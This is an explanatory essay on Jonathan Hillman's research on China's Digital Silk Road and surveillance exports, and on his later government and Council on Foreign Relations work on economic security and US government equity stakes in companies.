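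He also thought that China's desire for control would limit its reach. Beijing routes international internet traffic through a few chokepoints and requires foreign carriers to work with one of three state-owned companies. This makes censorship easier but discourages foreign networks from connecting in China. About 80 percent of China's international traffic therefore passes through American and European carriers, and no mainland Chinese city ranks among the world's best-connected hubs. The argument is strong for cables and data traffic but weaker for cameras and phone masts, because a police force in Nairobi can use Chinese cameras however closed China's internet is.

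Hillman recommended offering affordable alternatives, as he had for ports in 2018, because in much of the world "cost trumps security". He wanted the United States to lead a coalition of wealthy democracies that would also bring in large developing countries, starting with India. The coalition would finance digital projects, help buyers estimate maintenance costs before they signed, and certify cities that met standards for privacy and data security. He also wanted a public campaign to expose false claims about Chinese products, as he and McCalpin had done for Kenya.

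Hillman's most direct evidence on surveillance exports came from a training course offered by Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, for people who install and operate its systems. He told Chater that he was struck by the "total absence of safeguards". The instructions were all about seeing more and seeing better, and included no reminder to check local regulations. He thought that selling to anyone gave such companies a short-term advantage but could provoke a backlash later. The evidence is unusual because it shows what the company taught its own customers, but one course is a small sample, and he did not compare it with the training that Western camera makers offer.

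### What reviewers objected to

Walter Hudson (2022), in a review also titled *The Digital Silk Road*, called the book "an essential first step" in understanding the challenge from China. Hudson, who teaches at the US National Defense University, had doubts about the coalition. European companies held less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's large digital companies, so Europe might contribute little. The two main US agencies for overseas finance had a combined limit of $195 billion, far short of the trillions a full American equivalent would need.

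Others thought Hillman exaggerated the threat. The Chatham House magazine *The World Today* introduced El Kadi's *Are we caught in China's web?* (2021) as a critique of "an alarmist account" of Beijing's ambitions. Hillman has a partial answer, since he told the commission that China's dominance was "far from assured" and that telecommunications systems were "neither inherently good nor bad", and warned in the book against overreaction.

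But his language is often less cautious. CSIS's introduction to Hillman's *The Digital Silk Road* describes "a contest America cannot afford to lose", and the testimony has a section called "Navigating the Battlefield". He and McCalpin had written in the cloud study that Chinese hackers "reportedly" took data from the African Union's headquarters, but in the testimony six months later he stated as fact that its servers had secretly sent data to Beijing for five years. He also listed malfunctioning cameras in Pakistan and a subsea cable that brought Cameroon little but debt as signs of "digital dependency". His first book's argument against reading strategic success into bad projects applies to these examples too.

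Table.Media's *Book Review* (2021) found many interesting details in Hillman's book but said that its picture of a Digital Silk Road "often remains vague". Hillman would probably agree that the concept is vague, because it has no official criteria. Dividing it into four areas makes the book easier to follow but does not show that Beijing coordinates them. The two Huawei datasets are much more precise, because anyone can check whether a deal meets their stated rules.

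E-International Relations' *Review* criticizes Hillman for concentrating on security and saying too little about what developing countries gain from cheaper technology, or why they choose a Chinese supplier over an American one. His studies explain the choice of supplier better than the benefits. He and McCalpin described the price, the loans and the convenience of buying everything from one company, and they urged American officials to have "empathy for the tradeoffs" that poorer governments face. In 2019 they called for research that would weigh costs against benefits, but their 2021 study counted the deals that went wrong without measuring how many worked well.

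### What later research found

Economists and political scientists have since tested some of these ideas with larger datasets and better methods. Carter and Carter studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They found that market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid explained where the projects went, but the type of government did not. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of the research, adds that poorer and more populous countries were the most likely customers. This supports Hillman and McCalpin's suspicion that economics mattered as much as politics.

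Carter and Carter also studied the technology's effects after it arrived, using data from countries without Huawei projects to estimate how digital repression would otherwise have developed in each recipient country. In autocracies, the projects led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, online filtering and punishment of people for what they posted. They found none of these effects in democracies, which they attribute to privacy laws, courts, independent media and active civil societies. Hillman and McCalpin had no data on the effects when they wrote in 2019 that "local context is key" to how governments use Safe City products. Carter and Carter's findings are the best evidence so far that they were right.

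Exports of surveillance technology in the narrower sense follow a clearer political pattern. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, mainly for facial recognition. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies bought an average of 8.5 systems each, 2.2 of them from China. Strong democracies bought an average of 18.2, but only 1.6 from China. Chinese companies had about 26 percent of the deals in the first group and 9 percent in the second. American exports were not similarly tilted toward autocracies and weak democracies.

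Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance systems in years of political unrest. They saw no similar increase in purchases of other advanced Chinese technology, or among mature democracies. Companies may not disclose embarrassing sales, but the results were similar when the researchers excluded American exports, which they thought were the most likely to go undisclosed.

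The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Carter and Carter counted all kinds of Huawei telecommunications projects, while Beraja and colleagues counted surveillance deals by any company. A government that wants a cheap phone network may buy from Huawei whatever its politics, but one that faces protests and wants facial recognition seems to have another reason to buy from Chinese companies.

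Hillman's remedy of affordable alternatives could win over the first kind of buyer, but a government that wants cameras to identify protesters is unlikely to prefer a system with privacy safeguards, even at the same price.

Even buyers who care mainly about price may need a loan, so an American supplier that matched Huawei's price might also have to find them a lender. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports on a study of 11 African countries by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre. The study found that Nigeria had spent the most on Chinese surveillance technology, more than $470 million, and that the large loans behind such systems were conditional on buying Chinese equipment and services. Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* also describes Chinese credit lines for systems in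 cities such as Nairobi, Lusaka and Abuja.

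## What has he done in government and at the Council on Foreign Relations since 2022?

Hillman had argued since 2018 that the United States should help other countries pay for alternatives to Chinese infrastructure. He joined the State Department in 2022 and the Commerce Department a year later, both of which could act on that advice. Very little of his work at either department is public. His later work at CFR is much better documented, and most of it concerns what the US government should subsidise, buy or own at home.

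### Advising two secretaries

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Hillman was the lead member for economics and co-lead for technology on the State Department's policy planning staff. Secretary George Marshall created this small group in 1947 to give the secretary of state longer-range advice. Its members write strategy papers and question other offices' proposals, but do not run embassies or programmes.

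Antony Blinken was secretary of state throughout 2022 and 2023, though Hillman's biography there doesn't name him. In May 2022 Blinken summed up his China policy as "invest, align, compete", meaning that the United States would spend more on its own industry and research, work closely with allies, and compete with China from that position. A month later the G7 governments launched the Partnership for Global Infrastructure and Investment, which aimed to raise $600 billion for projects in developing countries by 2027. The partnership is close to what Hillman had recommended, but he cannot have originated it in his new job, because the G7 had announced an earlier version in 2021.

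At Commerce, Hillman advised Secretary Gina Raimondo on finance, infrastructure and trade. Her department was distributing money under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law meant to bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States. At a launch event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Task Force Report* (2025), Raimondo said that $39 billion of the law's $52 billion was for companies. The department paid them in instalments as they met milestones, and she recruited investors from Wall Street to negotiate the terms. Commerce also tightened its limits on chip exports to China in October 2023 and led talks on supply chains with 13 other Indo-Pacific countries.

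Hillman's duties seem closer to those talks than to the chip factories, but his biographies don't link him to either. The best clue to what he learned from the job is a report he wrote afterwards, with Raimondo as one of its three chairs.

### The task force on economic security

CFR's task forces bring together former officials, executives and academics to agree on policy recommendations. Hillman directed the economic security task force, which worked for nearly a year, and wrote its report, *U.S. Economic Security* (2025). Raimondo chaired the task force with Justin Muzinich, deputy treasury secretary in Trump's first term, and James Taiclet, chief executive of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The 25 members, including Hillman and the chairs, endorsed the report's "general policy thrust" but not necessarily every recommendation.

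Economic security is a broad term, since most of the economy affects national security somehow. The task force narrowed it to keeping the American lead in artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technology and biotechnology. It found government intervention easiest to justify where markets fail, either because investors avoid an important technology or because an unfriendly country controls a vital supply.

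The three technologies have different problems. AI is well funded, with $109.1 billion of private investment in the United States in 2024, but its data centres depend on Chinese components and minerals. Quantum computing is underfunded because a machine that solves practical problems may not arrive until some time between 2030 and 2040. By 2023 China had put $15.3 billion of public money into quantum technology, more than twice what the American government and private investors had spent together.

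American dependence on China is growing in biotechnology. About 80 percent of the basic ingredients for drugs consumed in the United States come from China, and nearly 80 percent of American biotech companies have at least one contract with a Chinese firm. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The Economic Security Challenge, With Jonathan Hillman*, Hillman called biotechnology "probably the most alarming of the three areas".

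The table lists some of the proposals with their costs. Muzinich estimated that the whole programme would cost from the high single-digit billions to the low double-digit billions.

| Proposal | Public cost | Private investment expected |
|---|---|---|
| Factories for semiconductor chemicals | $3 billion | Up to $17 billion |
| Plants that assemble circuit boards for AI servers | $900 million | $1.6 billion |
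| Tax credit for substrates, which connect chips to circuit boards | $750 million | Over $2 billion |
| Two quantum computers for the Defense Department | $1.3 billion | $13 billion |

The last column is less impressive than it looks. The circuit-board grants would cover up to 35 percent of the cost of each plant, and $900 million is 36 percent of $2.5 billion, so the other $1.6 billion is just the remaining cost of the plants. Counting it as new investment assumes that no company would have built any of these plants without a grant. The consulting firm McKinsey supplied the research behind both the investment estimates and the claim that China spent $900 billion on the three technologies in ten years. The endnote for that claim cites only a "high-level analysis of recent investments", so readers cannot check it.

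Some of the mineral figures also conflict. The task force wanted the United States to get no more than 65 percent of any critical mineral from one country by 2035. In its chart of minerals above that limit, China's share of US imports is 81 percent for tungsten and 80 percent for gallium. In an appendix table in the same report, China's share of the supply is 27 percent for tungsten and 19 percent for gallium. Some of these figures are probably shares of world production and others shares of US imports. By the lower figures, the United States has already met the target for both metals.

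The task force makes a stronger case on export controls, where it recommended fewer controls with heavier penalties. In 2021 the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them had 190 enforcement agents and analysts, three of them in China and Hong Kong, to police more than 32 million exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The bureau's largest fine, $300 million, was less than the revenue from the illegal sales it punished.

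It also recommended an Economic Security Center at Commerce to coordinate policy, hire technical experts and exchange information with companies. Hillman explained that Commerce already has most of the relevant powers. That is reasonable, though he and Raimondo had both recently worked there.

The report ends with four tests for any intervention, drawn from conversations with a few dozen former officials. Is there a market failure that threatens national security? Is the objective clear? Can the policy work? Do its benefits outweigh its costs, including retaliation and harm to innovation? The questions are sensible, but they set no thresholds, so two officials could easily give opposite answers about the same company.

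### What critics said about the report

Axios' *Government needs to intervene to support tech sector, bipartisan group says* (2025) described the case for intervention as a new consensus among some business leaders and former officials of both administrations. No member published a dissent. The economist Laura Tyson endorsed the report but added a statement saying that deep federal cuts to basic research and attacks on the independence of universities were damaging the source of many breakthroughs. The report praises several Trump administration plans and doesn't discuss those cuts.

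The sharpest criticism came from Responsible Statecraft's *Booming tech sector wants govt intervention for 'national security'*, which pointed out that many members could profit from the subsidies they proposed. Several worked for investment firms with money in technology, and Lockheed Martin gets 73 percent of its revenue from the US government.

The recommendations may still be right, and people who know these industries usually have money in them. But some of the proposals would help Lockheed Martin much more obviously than AI, quantum computing or biotechnology. The task force wanted the Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, to devote up to 10 percent of its portfolio to defence exports, and perhaps 20 percent later. It also wanted teams in American embassies to promote arms sales.

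Tariffs are the report's other weak point. *CFR Launches New Task Force on Economic Security* listed them among the tools to study, but the final report barely discusses them. When the moderator asked about this at the launch, Muzinich and Raimondo said that tariffs had a place, and Raimondo added that they already got plenty of attention. That attention is a poor reason to say so little about the largest American economic intervention of the year, especially in a report that recommends that officials weigh the costs to households and allies.

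### Private capital and stockpiles

Two months before the report came out, Hillman published "America's Private-Capital Advantage" in *Foreign Affairs* with Sadek Wahba, a fellow task force member and a founder of the infrastructure investor I Squared Capital. Hillman summarized their argument at the launch, saying that the United States will not spend public money on China's scale, "but we've got these capital markets". On this view, limited public money should go where it attracts much larger private sums.

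The task force proposed that the government do this by guaranteeing loans to start-ups, promising to buy products before they exist, or speeding up security reviews for investors from trusted countries. Guarantees and purchase promises attract money because they move some of the risk from investors to taxpayers, but that also means they can be expensive when a project fails.

Raimondo's account of the chip industry shows the problem with relying on private capital. She said American companies dominated the production of chip-making chemicals in the mid-1980s and now make almost none, because it was cheaper to produce them in Asia. Investors will fund a less profitable American factory only as long as the government makes up the difference.

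In June 2026 Hillman and his CFR colleague Ishaan Thakker published "The Stockpile Gap", on securing strategic materials. Hillman had already set out the basic plan in the CFR task force's report. The task force asked Congress for $2 billion to expand the National Defense Stockpile, the government's emergency reserve of materials, which held little or no gallium, neodymium or helium-3, among others. It also wanted Congress to loosen rules such as annual purchase limits, and to pay drug companies to keep six months' supply of ingredients for essential medicines.

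A stockpile mainly provides time to respond to a sudden crisis, when new mines can't help because the average American mine takes 29 years to start operating. It can also support new producers by giving them a customer. But China was already using export licences to stop foreign buyers from stockpiling rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, so the United States may struggle to buy the materials it most needs to store.

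### Counting Washington's investments

Hillman's largest current project is a database of the US government's stakes in companies. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) lists deals since January 2025 that give the government shares or something similar. It uses public sources to record each deal's terms, the agency and its legal authority, any private or foreign partners, and milestones for checking progress.

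Hillman's method for tracking the U.S. government's corporate stakes closely resembles his work at CSIS. He again collects individual deals from scattered documents because the government making them does not publish a full list, though this time it is the U.S. government. A Treasury spokesperson told Fortune that agencies report their stakes "in different ways" depending on the law they use (*The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, 2026). Fortune called Hillman's tracker the most complete public accounting of the stakes.

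Press figures mostly agree with the tracker's. A Bloomberg headline in April 2026 put the total near $21 billion, and a Marketplace headline in August put it at $27.6 billion, the same as the tracker's figure for 30 July.

| Date in 2026 | Announced investment | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| April | Nearly $21 billion | 16 |
| July | $26.7 billion | 30 |
| 30 July | $27.6 billion | 37 |
| Early November | $30.3 billion | 48 |

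The April total comes from Bloomberg, and the number of deals for that month comes from Hillman's analysis in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*. The first July row comes from the Council's *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, an earlier version of the tracker. The early November row comes from Hillman in the same source, shortly before an update on the 13th. The 48 deals in that row are consistent with a *Wall Street Journal* headline of 30 October about "more than 40 companies", since a company can sign more than one deal.

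The number of deals tripled between April and November, but their total value rose by less than half. The first 16 averaged about $1.3 billion each, and the next 32 about $290 million. By November, the Commerce Department accounted for 29 of the deals and the Defense Department for 13.

These are announced amounts, which do not show how much the government has paid or what its shares are worth. Some of the money is not new. The Biden administration had already committed about $10 billion in CHIPS Act support to Intel, the chipmaker, before the government received its 10 percent stake. Fortune found that other entries, including nine quantum computing deals that Commerce announced in a single week, were closer to preliminary terms than to signed contracts. Readers could misuse his total much as he thought analysts had misused BRI announcements, although he labels the investments as announced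 and lists milestones for tracking them.

Nine of the first 16 deals were for critical minerals, and half included debt as well as equity. The Defense Department signed a ten-year agreement to buy all the magnets that the rare-earth company MP Materials makes, at no less than a fixed price. The government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto major business decisions. Other deals include warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. One would let the Defense Department buy another 3.75 percent of the mining company Trilogy Metals for a cent a share.

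Hillman also reported that the first 16 deals had brought in $4.75 billion from partners, including American banks and an Emirati state fund. That is about 23 cents for each dollar of the roughly $21 billion in public investment. The task force had projected between $1.50 and $10 of private money per public dollar for its main proposals. The comparison is harsh, because Intel accounts for much of the total and private investors may put in more later. But so far the deals provide little evidence that a small amount of public money will attract a much larger private sum.

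### Should the government own shares?

Hillman cautiously favours Washington's equity deals. At the launch he called this "an exciting period" because officials were willing to experiment, and said that equity was only one tool among several. In his view the deals address real weaknesses in supply chains, which China exposed when it restricted rare-earth exports in 2025. He told Fortune that the real test would be whether Washington could manage its stakes. Officials must decide how to vote their shares and what to do when a company misses its targets. Several important milestones fall in 2028.

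He gave more demanding advice on the podcast when asked about governments picking winners. He recalled Solyndra, a solar company that failed after receiving support from the Obama administration, and said officials should warn the public about risks and get several companies to compete where possible. Buying a tenth of Intel does the opposite because it ties the government to one company's success.

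Opponents object to the ownership itself. Lincicome (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism* that it threatens the market competition behind American prosperity. Cato's *Uncle Sam Shareholder* adds that the administration made these deals unilaterally while Republicans in Congress did nothing. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, calls the stakes bids for control "without an exit strategy", unlike past bailouts, which were rescues.

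Klaassen's point about exits is the hardest for Hillman to answer. Hillman's four tests help an official decide whether to intervene and include reviewing costs as new facts emerge, but they don't cover when the government should sell. Raimondo's objection is narrower, since she accepts public investment but prefers a strategy with stated goals to "one off deals" with individual companies.

In July 2026 Hillman appeared on *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode about the AI company's offer to give the government 5 percent of its shares. Such a stake seems to fail the task force's first test, that a policy should correct a market failure, because the task force had found no shortage of private investment in AI.

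Crebo-Rediker, a CFR colleague who observed the task force, takes a position close to Hillman's in *The Shareholder State* (2026). She supports using equity as part of a wider plan for supply chains, but describes the present holdings as "a portfolio without a manager". Hillman had found a similar lack of central control in the BRI, and Chinese provinces and builders took advantage of it. American companies looking for federal money could do the same, because four agencies are making deals under different laws.
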